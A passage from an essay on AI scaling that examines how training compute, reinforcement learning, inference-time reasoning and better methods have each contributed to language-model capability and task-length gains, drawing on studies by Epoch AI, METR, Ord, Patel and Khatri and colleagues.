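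The slopes may also credit compute with some of the gains that came from better methods, because newer models tend to have both. Recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 scored above older models with the same compute, which Denain attributes to better methods. Training after the pre-training stage is one way to get such a gain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can shift scores substantially while pre-training compute stays the same. Denain also had to leave out many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because compute estimates for them weren't available.

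Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. This is the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and on its scale capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b,

where C is capability, F the training compute, k the slope, and b a term that rises as methods improve. To find k, the team needed groups of models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and data. It had enough data for three, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the average was 0.168.

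With the average slope, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so with unchanged methods ten times the compute would cover a little over a third of the distance between them. Covering the full distance would take about 500 times the compute, or about 190 times with the LLaMA 2 slope and over 6,000 times with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. Because the slope k is in an exponent, modest differences in k produce enormous differences in the compute estimate. They also make the range of the paper's estimate of software progress extremely wide.

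Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. They also warn that better methods might change k as well as b, in which case a slope from Meta's models would not apply to frontier models. Still, the straight line helps explain the S-shaped curves. If capability rises evenly with the logarithm of compute, each benchmark's score stays near its floor until models approach its difficulty, climbs over the next few tenfold increases in compute, and then levels off while capability keeps rising.

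### Why small gains in reliability allow much longer tasks

A score on short questions can understate progress for another reason, which is that long tasks consist of many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the consequence. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and any error ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives

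H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success at each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to a single-step benchmark, which most people would call a plateau, but it makes the longest task a model can complete ten times as long. In this range, task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so each time a model halves its error rate, it can complete tasks twice as long, even though each halving adds fewer points to the score than the last.

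In this formula, −ln(p) is the loss on a step, the subject of the previous section, so the task length a model completes half the time is ln(2), or 0.693, divided by its loss per step. A step in a well-defined task usually has a right answer, unlike the next word of a newspaper article, so its loss may have no floor above zero.

This arithmetic assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake, but neither is true of real models.

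A model can complete longer tasks if it repairs its own errors. Suppose a model with 99 per cent accuracy notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage. Only one step in a thousand then ends in a lasting error, and the model gets through 693 steps instead of 69, with no improvement in its first attempts. A model that repaired every error could complete tasks of any length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* likewise explains that an "infinite" time horizon would mean only that a system can finish tasks of any length, not that it can do anything. In practice, some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

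Making one error can also make a model more likely to make others. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99 per cent accurate on each turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

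To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled the length of a conversation better, but past errors still led them to make more. This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

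Reasoning also extended what models could do in a single turn. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than about six numbers at once. GPT-5, using reasoning, reached 2,176 steps at 80 per cent accuracy, against 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the simple formula held, GPT-5's accuracy at each step would have been 99.99 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's 99.95 per cent, a difference too small for almost any ordinary benchmark to detect. These were the models of 2025, and adding up numbers is much simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

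### Does the formula fit real tasks?

METR's software tasks don't divide neatly into steps, but the time a person would take can stand in for the number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. The 50 per cent time horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50 per cent becomes 25 per cent. The rule predicts that the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 minutes at 80 per cent and 59 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

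Under this rule, horizons would be much shorter for work that needs high reliability. The 99 per cent horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50 per cent one. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 99 per cent horizon would be about two minutes.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's failure rate seemed to fall as the task went on. This would make agents better at very long tasks than the half-life rule suggests and worse at short ones. But two curves that fitted the data about equally well gave 99 per cent horizons that differed by a factor of 20, so Ord called those horizons deeply uncertain.

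Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, doubts that the curve can reveal a falling failure rate. Even if every task had a constant failure rate, the combined curve could look as if the rate were falling, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Agents would start failing the harder tasks at shorter lengths, so most successes on long tasks would come from the easier ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

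Zhao learns more from repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In METR's data, succeeding twice was more likely than that. For a typical frontier model in the newer release, two successes at a given length were about as likely as one success at 1.4 times that length. Under Zhao's assumptions, this is evidence that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded. It could equally mean that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a human. The result disappears for frontier models in the newer release when Zhao uses only the tasks that METR timed with real people.

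Lower error rates allow longer tasks on any of these accounts, so the basic lesson of the compounding formula holds. But the formula's exact numbers do not apply to real work, least of all at 99 per cent reliability.

### How time horizons have grown with compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares the estimated compute that OpenAI used for research and training each year from 2018 to 2025 with the time horizons of its models. The compute estimates are based partly on OpenAI's tax filings. Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate, so a tenfold increase in compute accompanied about a tenfold increase in time horizon.

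OpenAI's methods also improved over the same years, so the longer horizons may not have come from compute alone. To hold methods fixed, Whitfill and colleagues looked within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within these families, the horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute made it 2.8 times as long. Ho and colleagues' average slope implies a factor of about 4, using a formula that converts capability scores into time horizons. Their slope for Llama 3.1 alone also implies 2.8, but this is hardly independent confirmation because the two studies' models overlap so much.

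Either figure is far better than the loss curves would imply. With methods fixed, if the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.45, doubling it takes 4.6 times as much compute. If errors on the steps of a task fell in proportion to the removable loss on ordinary text, doubling the horizon would take 50 to 90 times as much. So models probably improve faster on the steps that determine whether a task succeeds than on text in general, or they get better at recovering from mistakes.

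The evidence for the 0.45 is thin. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, and they inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The largest models also fell somewhat below the line, partly, perhaps, because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use more compute. Correcting for this improved the fit but left some sign of diminishing returns.

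Whitfill and colleagues also argue that if growth in compute halved, growth in time horizons would halve too. They reason that compute is used for experiments as well as training, and that experiments produce better methods. If the model includes human researchers as well, growth in time horizons falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But they assume that experiment compute is the main limit on finding better methods, and that AI systems will not speed up the search by doing the research themselves. The historical match between compute and time horizons cannot show whether these assumptions are right, because any two quantities that grow exponentially can be matched in this way. The apparent acceleration in time horizons since 2024 is also some evidence against a constant relation between the two.

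## Why reinforcement learning was expected to slow progress

The scaling laws described so far come almost entirely from pre-training. From 2024, developers put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, where the returns looked much worse. This gave people who followed the field a specific reason to expect progress to slow. The argument was good, and most of its arithmetic still holds.

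### Patel's argument

When Patel announced his prize in April 2026, he gave two reasons to expect reinforcement learning to slow progress. First, longer tasks give less feedback. A model learning to do days of work has to finish the work before anyone can tell whether it did it right, so each FLOP of training gives it less to learn from. Second, reinforcement-learning compute had risen by many orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to o1 and o3, and nobody could immediately repeat that increase. Yet progress stayed fast, and rumours about unreleased models suggested that it was speeding up.

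Patel said the point about feedback depends on developers still using something like a naive policy gradient, which makes every token of a successful attempt a little more likely and every token of a failed one a little less likely. The whole attempt gets a single score, whether it took a paragraph or a week of programming. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else improves fast enough to make up the shortfall.

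Patel had asked a simpler version of the question a year earlier, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Questions about the Future of AI*. He wondered whether progress would slow because a model had to do two hours of computer work before anyone could grade it. He didn't raise the point about the budget. In fact, in the same list he cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning, and asked why they didn't spend more.

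### How little a grade conveys

Ord put numbers on the feedback problem in October 2025, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He counts information in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most an untrained model can learn from seeing the next token. A model well into pre-training already expects much of what comes, and Ord puts the remaining surprise at about 3 bits per token. (Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats is 2.8 bits.)

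A pass or fail result gives at most 1 bit of information, however long the attempt. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, generated about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, and a later version generated about 23,000. At those lengths, a result gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt might take a million tokens for software tasks at the limit of what o3 could do, which take a person about an hour and a half.

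| Kind of training | Most the model can learn per token | Pre-training's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training, well under way | about 3 bits | |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000-token attempts | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning, million-token attempts | 0.000001 bits | 3,000,000 times |

Longer tasks don't necessarily mean fewer graded attempts in total. If attempts lengthen in step with METR's time horizon, which Ord takes to double every seven months, they get 3.3 times as long each year. If reinforcement-learning compute grows fivefold a year, a developer training a model of the same size can still run 1.5 times as many attempts as the year before. The number of attempts falls only if the horizon doubles faster than about every five months, or if compute grows less than 3.3-fold a year.

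The figure of 3 bits also overstates how much a model can learn from each token in pre-training because, as Patel notes in a post about bits per sample on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, much of it is noise that no model can learn to predict. According to the two fits of the Chinchilla law, only 8 to 13 per cent of Chinchilla's loss could still be removed, or 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token. This narrows the gap by about a factor of ten, but it remains in the thousands for the shorter attempts.

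Patel's post adds a second problem, which is that a grade conveys a full bit only if the model passes about half the time. If the model nearly always fails, another failure conveys almost no information. Pre-training has the opposite pattern, because the model sees the right answer and learns most when it had given that answer a low probability. If p is the chance of a correct answer, seeing the right answer conveys −log₂ p bits, while a pass or fail grade conveys −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average.

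| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Once a model succeeds more than half the time, it learns more from a grade on its own answer than from seeing the correct one. A model that starts by guessing has to raise its success rate by several orders of magnitude to reach that point, and Patel argues that each tenfold increase takes about the same amount of compute. Reinforcement learning is therefore nearly useless until some other kind of training has made the model fairly competent.

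Ord stresses that all these figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn from a token. They also weight every bit equally, although whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

### What the next tenfold step costs

Ord used OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 to see how much reinforcement-learning compute had improved capability. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, but the spacing shows that compute increased about 100-fold while the AIME score rose from about 33 to 66 per cent. A later chart, which covers both models, shows a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Ord's rule of thumb is that going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

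That amounts to 15 points for each tenfold increase, while Denain's slopes for training compute on two other benchmarks were 12 and 17 points. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks differ and Denain's slopes include some gains from better methods, but it gives little reason to think that a tenfold increase helps much less in reinforcement learning than elsewhere. Ord's estimate that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the compute is far more pessimistic. He calls it an educated guess, and because it combines several rough conversions between kinds of compute, it is much weaker evidence than the charts.

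The early increases in reinforcement learning compute were unusual because they started from almost nothing. Suppose pre-training compute stays at 1 unit while reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold at each step. The last column shows how long each step takes if the developer's total compute grows fivefold a year.

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total | Time needed |
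| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | under 1 month |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times | 4 to 5 months |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | 13 months |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times | 17 months |

Ord illustrates the move from o1 to o3 as an increase in reinforcement learning from 0.01 to 0.1 times the compute used for pre-training. This tenfold increase raised total compute by about 9 per cent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The 15 points that once took weeks of growth in compute would then take over a year. Gains from scaling up reinforcement learning would slow greatly but wouldn't stop.

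Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that reinforcement learning compute would reach the overall compute frontier by about 2026. Developers publish little about how close they are. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of R1, took 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. But a chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. The part of Patel's argument about budgets therefore looks right, at least for reinforcement learning by itself.

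### What happened when one team kept spending

Charts of frontier models mix changes in compute with changes in everything else. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) kept the model and the problems fixed in most of their runs. The team, largely at Meta, used over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour).

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 of which the team held back for testing. In the standard set-up, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per training step, and an automatic checker marked every final answer right or wrong. Every 100 steps, the team measured the pass rate on the problems it had held back. After an initial rapid rise, the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

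R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the starting pass rate and A the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues report these constants for several set-ups. The table below uses them to work out how much of the eventual gain a run has made when the model may write up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt, and when it may write 32,000.

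| GPU-hours | Share of gain, 14,000-token limit | Share of gain, 32,000-token limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 70% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 90% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 97% | 66% |
| 32,000 | 99% | 88% |
| Ceiling (pass rate) | 61.0% | 64.5% |

Returns diminish quickly. With the shorter limit, doubling the compute from 16,000 to 32,000 GPU-hours adds only the last couple of per cent of the gain. Results with the longer limit support Patel's point about long tasks, and more strongly than expected from the bit-counting. Allowing 2.3 times as many tokens multiplied the compute needed for half the gain by 4.4, but the model's final pass rate was higher than it could ever have reached with short attempts.

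The curve was also predictable. In the largest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, the team fitted the formula to the first half and forecast a ceiling of 64.5 per cent for the pass rate, which levelled off near there. A power law fitted to the same data predicted 100 per cent.

More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. It reduced a mismatch between the chips that produce attempts and the chips that train the model on them, which computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. A better formula for turning grades into adjustments also raised the ceiling, as did larger batches of attempts, although the larger batches looked worse early on. Other choices, such as how the team rescaled the grades or a scheme that reduced the wait between producing attempts and learning from them, mainly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling.

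When the team took its finished recipe and undid the improvements one at a time, nearly all the runs reached the same ceiling, within the 2-point margin of error, and differed mostly in efficiency. A fix that is decisive in a poor recipe can therefore add almost nothing to a good one.

The ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems. When Khatri and colleagues switched to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, the ceiling rose to 71 per cent, and Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer that has reached one ceiling can move to a stronger model or, perhaps, to new problems. The study does not show how this works for tasks that take days, because even its longest attempts ended at about 32,000 tokens. Khatri and colleagues leave tasks with many rounds of action to future work.

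### Why so few bits go so far

Over 600 people entered Patel's competition. The three winning essays that the Dwarkesh Podcast published are about ending airborne disease, economic policy outside the main AI countries, and how AI companies could make money. None answers the question about reinforcement learning.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a blog post from July 2026, argues that it doesn't matter much that reinforcement learning provides far fewer bits of information than pre-training. According to the post, most of what pre-training provides about how to predict text is irrelevant to any given task, and acts as noise that obscures the few useful bits. A grade in reinforcement learning provides very little information, but all of it concerns whether the model succeeded.

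Khatri's experiment illustrates how little information a model can need to improve through reinforcement learning. The standard set-up produced 768 grades per step, and the pass rate rose fastest in roughly the first 1,000 steps. In that time the model received 768,000 grades, which is at most 96 kilobytes of information. At 3 bits per token, pre-training supplies as much in 256,000 tokens, about the length of two novels. Training on two more novels would be unlikely to make a model noticeably better at mathematics.

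The blog post argues that if the number of bits mattered most, training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts should work better than reinforcement learning, since it gives feedback at each token. The post reports that it works less well, but gives no figures, and its author calls the whole explanation speculative. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?*, an unsuccessful answer to the prize question, seems to claim the opposite, that training a model to imitate reasoning beats reinforcement learning. Both claims could be true, because the reasoning in the second case comes from a larger model and can contain skills that the smaller one lacks.

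This doesn't mean that a few bits can teach a model any skill. Khatri's team had trained the model on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning and similar text before reinforcement learning began. The blog post argues that reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly, but very precisely, so developers first prepare it with "mid-training" on material close to the skills they want. Mid-training uses ordinary next-token prediction, which provides many more bits, to raise the pass rate until grades become informative. This is a plausible account of how developers avoid the low pass rates at which, as the table above shows, grades carry little information.

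Developers might also get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit for unfinished work, or by training a second model to judge whether an attempt is going well before it ends. Patel describes both ideas but notes that DeepSeek had trouble making such signals work for R1. The blog post also says that methods of this kind have done poorly in language models. Ord doubts that even a finely graded score would convey more than a few useful bits. Developers may have found something better in private, but on this evidence the idea that they can get much more from each attempt is mostly conjecture.

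Some evidence supports a more modest improvement, which is to concentrate training on problems of medium difficulty, where a grade gives the most information. Khatri and colleagues ignored problems on which all 16 attempts got the same grade, since the model learns nothing from them, and stopped using problems once the model passed them at least 90 per cent of the time. Each change raised the performance ceiling when the team first tested it.

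### Learning long tasks from short ones

A model may be able to get better at long tasks without practising them, contrary to what Patel assumes. If a long task is a chain of steps, a model that becomes more reliable at each step can complete longer chains, as the compounding formula showed, and it can practise single steps with little compute.

Short tasks give more information per token than long ones, even though, as Ord notes, a model that already passes them nearly every time learns little from passing another. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and each step takes 1,000 tokens. A chain of 69 steps succeeds about half the time, so its grade conveys a full bit but takes 69,000 tokens. The grade for a single step conveys only 0.08 bits but takes 1,000 tokens, so it gives 5.6 times as much information per token. At 99.9 per cent reliability, the advantage of the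 single step grows to about 8 times.

This assumes that a long task consists only of steps the model can practise separately. A week of programming also requires planning and noticing that an earlier decision was a mistake, which nobody can learn from one-step exercises. Sinha and colleagues got long error-free runs from reasoning models, which may suggest that skills learned on short tasks transfer to long ones. But the team didn't control how those models had been trained, so the results can't show that practice on short tasks was responsible.

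Some of what a long task requires may also be easy to learn. The blogger Goedecke suggests in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that earlier models often failed because they weren't persistent. He points to an Apple experiment that asked models to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. He thinks the models failed because they recognized that the answer would take hundreds of moves and did not attempt it. The same models could easily write a program to solve the puzzle. If training on longer attempts mainly taught models to keep going, that small change in behavior could have let them complete much longer tasks. Goedecke calls this a pet theory and has no measurements to support it.

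### Better tasks, better models and fewer mistakes

Developers can also spend money on reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises. Each environment is a set of tasks with the software to attempt them in and a grader to mark the results. In 2025, Patel kept hearing that a shortage of environments was slowing developers down. A good environment has to be realistic and hard to cheat, and it has to reward partial progress often enough that a weak model still earns some reward. By December, according to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), a supply chain of companies was building environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

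Patel has since moved towards this kind of explanation. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), he wrote that models may not have become much better at learning from each example, and that developers seem instead to have made the data much broader and better. Developers' purchases of environments are well documented, but how much of the progress they explain is still a guess. The ceiling that Khatri's team found on one fixed set of problems is at best indirect evidence for this explanation.

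The essay from 12 Grams of Carbon rejects the focus on reinforcement learning altogether. It credits new pre-trained models, along with better data and better products built around the models, for the jumps to Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5, though these claims about particular models are an outsider's impressions. It argues that pre-training sets how good a model can become and reinforcement learning gets it there. Scout's higher ceiling and the table of pass rates both fit this view well.

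The essay also overstates the contrast between reinforcement learning, whose gains level off in an S-curve, and pre-training, whose gains follow power laws. Khatri's curve describes a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the power laws describe loss. Benchmark scores also follow an S-curve as pre-training grows. More importantly, Khatri's pass rate levelled off at 61 to 71 per cent, well below the maximum.

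Goedecke's main explanation is that developers waste a great deal of compute through plain mistakes and can make fast progress by fixing them. He cites a second-hand story that OpenAI's first attempt to train GPT-4 added up many small numbers in a low-precision format, which makes the total inaccurate once it gets large. He doesn't try to estimate how much compute the mistake wasted. Khatri's study does measure the effect of such fixes, at least on a small scale. Its precision fix raised the level at which performance plateaued from 52 to 61 per cent, which no amount of extra compute could have done. The team's initial recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, whereas the final one ran steadily to 100,000, so the team could use nearly 30 times as much compute without a new idea about intelligence.

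These fixes undermine the assumption that the amount of compute determines the results a developer gets. They also help explain why reinforcement learning could progress quickly while its methods were immature. A developer can fix each mistake only once, but new systems bring new mistakes, so it is hard to know how long such gains will last.

### Buying capability at inference

A developer that can't afford another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning can let the finished model reason for longer instead. In OpenAI's charts for o1, about 100 times the inference compute raised the AIME score from 20 to 80 per cent. Ord estimates that the same gain takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Tripling the length of the model's reasoning therefore raises the score about as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord finds a similar gain from inference in an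 early reasoning model from Anthropic, and a similar trade-off between the two kinds of compute when he compares o3 with o1 and GPT-5.

Models trained with reinforcement learning get much more out of thinking for longer than models without it. In one comparison, Ord found that this training let a model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Most of the improvement came from the longer reasoning, and a smaller part came from better reasoning at the same length. Reasoning training has also been estimated to be worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. Of all the answers to Patel's puzzle, this one has the most direct evidence from frontier models.

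But longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer, so which option is cheaper depends on how heavily people use the model. When reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pre-training, scaling it up tenfold adds about 9 per cent to the training bill. For a popular model, that is much cheaper than tripling the cost of every answer. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, scaling it up tenfold adds 4.5 times the existing training bill. Tripling the reasoning adds twice the existing cost of running the model, so it is cheaper unless running the model costs more than 2.25 times as much as training it did.

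Developers can reserve the longest reasoning for the hardest questions, which makes longer reasoning more attractive than the sum suggests. But each further gain still multiplies the compute required by a constant factor, so developers run into the same problem later. Patel also finds it hard to see what a model gains from extremely long reasoning. In its most expensive setting, o3 wrote 43 million words per task on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and he asked what it could have worked out near the end that it hadn't already.

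### Are the benchmarks flattering?

Progress in general ability may have slowed without the benchmarks showing it. Ord's own explanation for the success of reinforcement learning is similar. He suspects that a shortage of information limits how many things a model learns but has little effect on how well it learns them. DeepMind's early game-playing systems reached superhuman skill by reinforcement learning, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pre-training on the whole internet teaches a model thousands of things that developers did not specifically choose, whereas reinforcement learning teaches what they choose to grade. They chose mathematics and programming, which the best-known benchmarks also test.

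There are signs of such unevenness. Patel points to models that compete with the best human programmers in contests but leave obvious bugs in ordinary software. METR's far shorter horizons for vision-dependent tasks fit the same pattern. Goedecke adds that people find it hard to judge a model about as clever as they are, so a slowdown might go unnoticed. None of these observations measures how general ability has changed over time. Ord makes the testable prediction that users of new models should less often discover abilities the developers didn't know about, which happened regularly with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

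Narrow skills would seriously limit the value of recent progress, but they don't make the forecast of a slowdown correct. Patel's argument was about how much compute it takes to learn long tasks that can be graded. It should have applied most strongly to the kind of software tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, yet those horizons kept growing.

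## How much better methods and data contributed

Better practice tasks, reasoning training and the precision fix that Khatri's team found all let a developer get more capability from the same compute. Together, such gains make up software progress, which forecasters miss if they count only FLOP. By almost every estimate, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls severalfold each year, roughly as fast as training compute grows. But none of the estimates is precise, and recent work casts doubt on whether they measure new ideas at all.

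### Two ways to estimate it

The direct way is to fix a level of capability and track the training compute of the models that reach it. If one model needs F₁ FLOP and another, released t years later, gets to the same level with F₂, then

yearly software progress = (F₁ / F₂)^(1/t).

Ho and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their paper on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They divided the paper's capability scale, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. They found the first model in each band, then every later model in the band that used less compute than any before it. If a band had at least three such models, they fitted a line to the models' compute against their release dates.

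In the capability band from 1.7 to 2.0, which covers GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 40 a year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.5 × 10²³ a year later. Estimates for other bands ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. The bands from 1.2 to 1.5 and from 1.4 to 1.7 overlap, yet their estimates were 400 and 10, so much of the spread is probably noise.

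The other way is to fit a statistical model to capability, compute and time. Ho and colleagues used the straight line from their paper, C = k ln F + b, where b rises as methods improve. Two models with the same capability but different methods satisfy k ln F₁ + b₁ = k ln F₂ + b₂, and therefore

F₁ / F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / k).

The team used the average slope from Meta's three Llama families, k = 0.168, to calculate b for every model from its score and compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since exp(0.297 / 0.168) is 5.9, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. GPT-4, for example, scored 1.60 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, the same compute would have produced a score of about 1.90, and matching GPT-4's score would have required only 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

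In the same data, overall frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. On the central estimate, better methods therefore accounted for about half of the progress and more compute for the rest.

The answer depends heavily on k, and Ho and colleagues' estimates from one collection of models range from a 2.7-fold to a twentyfold yearly fall. The Llama 2 slope gives a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 slope a twentyfold one. Fitting one line through all models with known compute gives a steeper slope and only a 2.7-fold fall. They think this slope is too steep because some of the gains it attributes to compute came from better methods, which may also be true of Denain's slopes. An ordinary regression on compute and release date together gives a twentyfold fall.

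### The estimates side by side

The best-known earlier figure is from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an Epoch AI paper with the same lead author, Anson Ho. It studied pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Aaron Scher (2025) used more recent models to track the compute needed to reach fixed capability levels. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker derived an estimate in their paper on compute slowdowns. Ho reviewed all of these in a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter and gave his own best guess.

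| Estimate | Stage covered | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama slopes | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Mostly pre-training | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, fixed capability | Mostly pre-training | about 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 |
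| Scher, fixed capability | Mostly pre-training | 16 times (median) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges were produced in different ways. The two estimates of 3 and the regression have 95 per cent confidence intervals. The range of 1 to 50 combines the intervals for the Llama families, from the lowest bound to the highest, and 2 to 400 is just the spread between bands. Scher's range and the newsletter's are personal judgements held with 80 per cent confidence, though Ho jokes that his would change from day to day.

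Differences in the yearly figure compound quickly. Over three years, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 8 if it falls twofold each year, 1,000 if it falls tenfold, and 125,000 if it falls fiftyfold. Anyone who accepts the newsletter's range can therefore conclude that methods helped, but can say very little about how much they will contribute by the end of the decade.

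Other data suggest that the lower estimates are at least realistic. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released about five years earlier, but does much better on the MMLU exam questions. From that gap, the newsletter estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score fell twofold to fivefold each year. In image recognition, an earlier study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, "several times a year" seems a fair description, because the data can't support a single number.

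### Where the estimates can go wrong

The fixed-capability method gives absurd estimates when two companies release similar models close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. With t = 1/12, the formula gives software progress of 5¹² times a year, or about 244 million. The sensible explanation is that OpenAI was already better than xAI at turning compute into capability.

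Whitfill raised a related objection to the statistical approach, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper. One of Ho's models assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. But laboratories differ, and if those with the most compute also have the best methods, as they may, a regression can't separate the effects of the two on scores. The resulting bias could go in either direction, and true progress might be as much as nine times slower than the model estimated.

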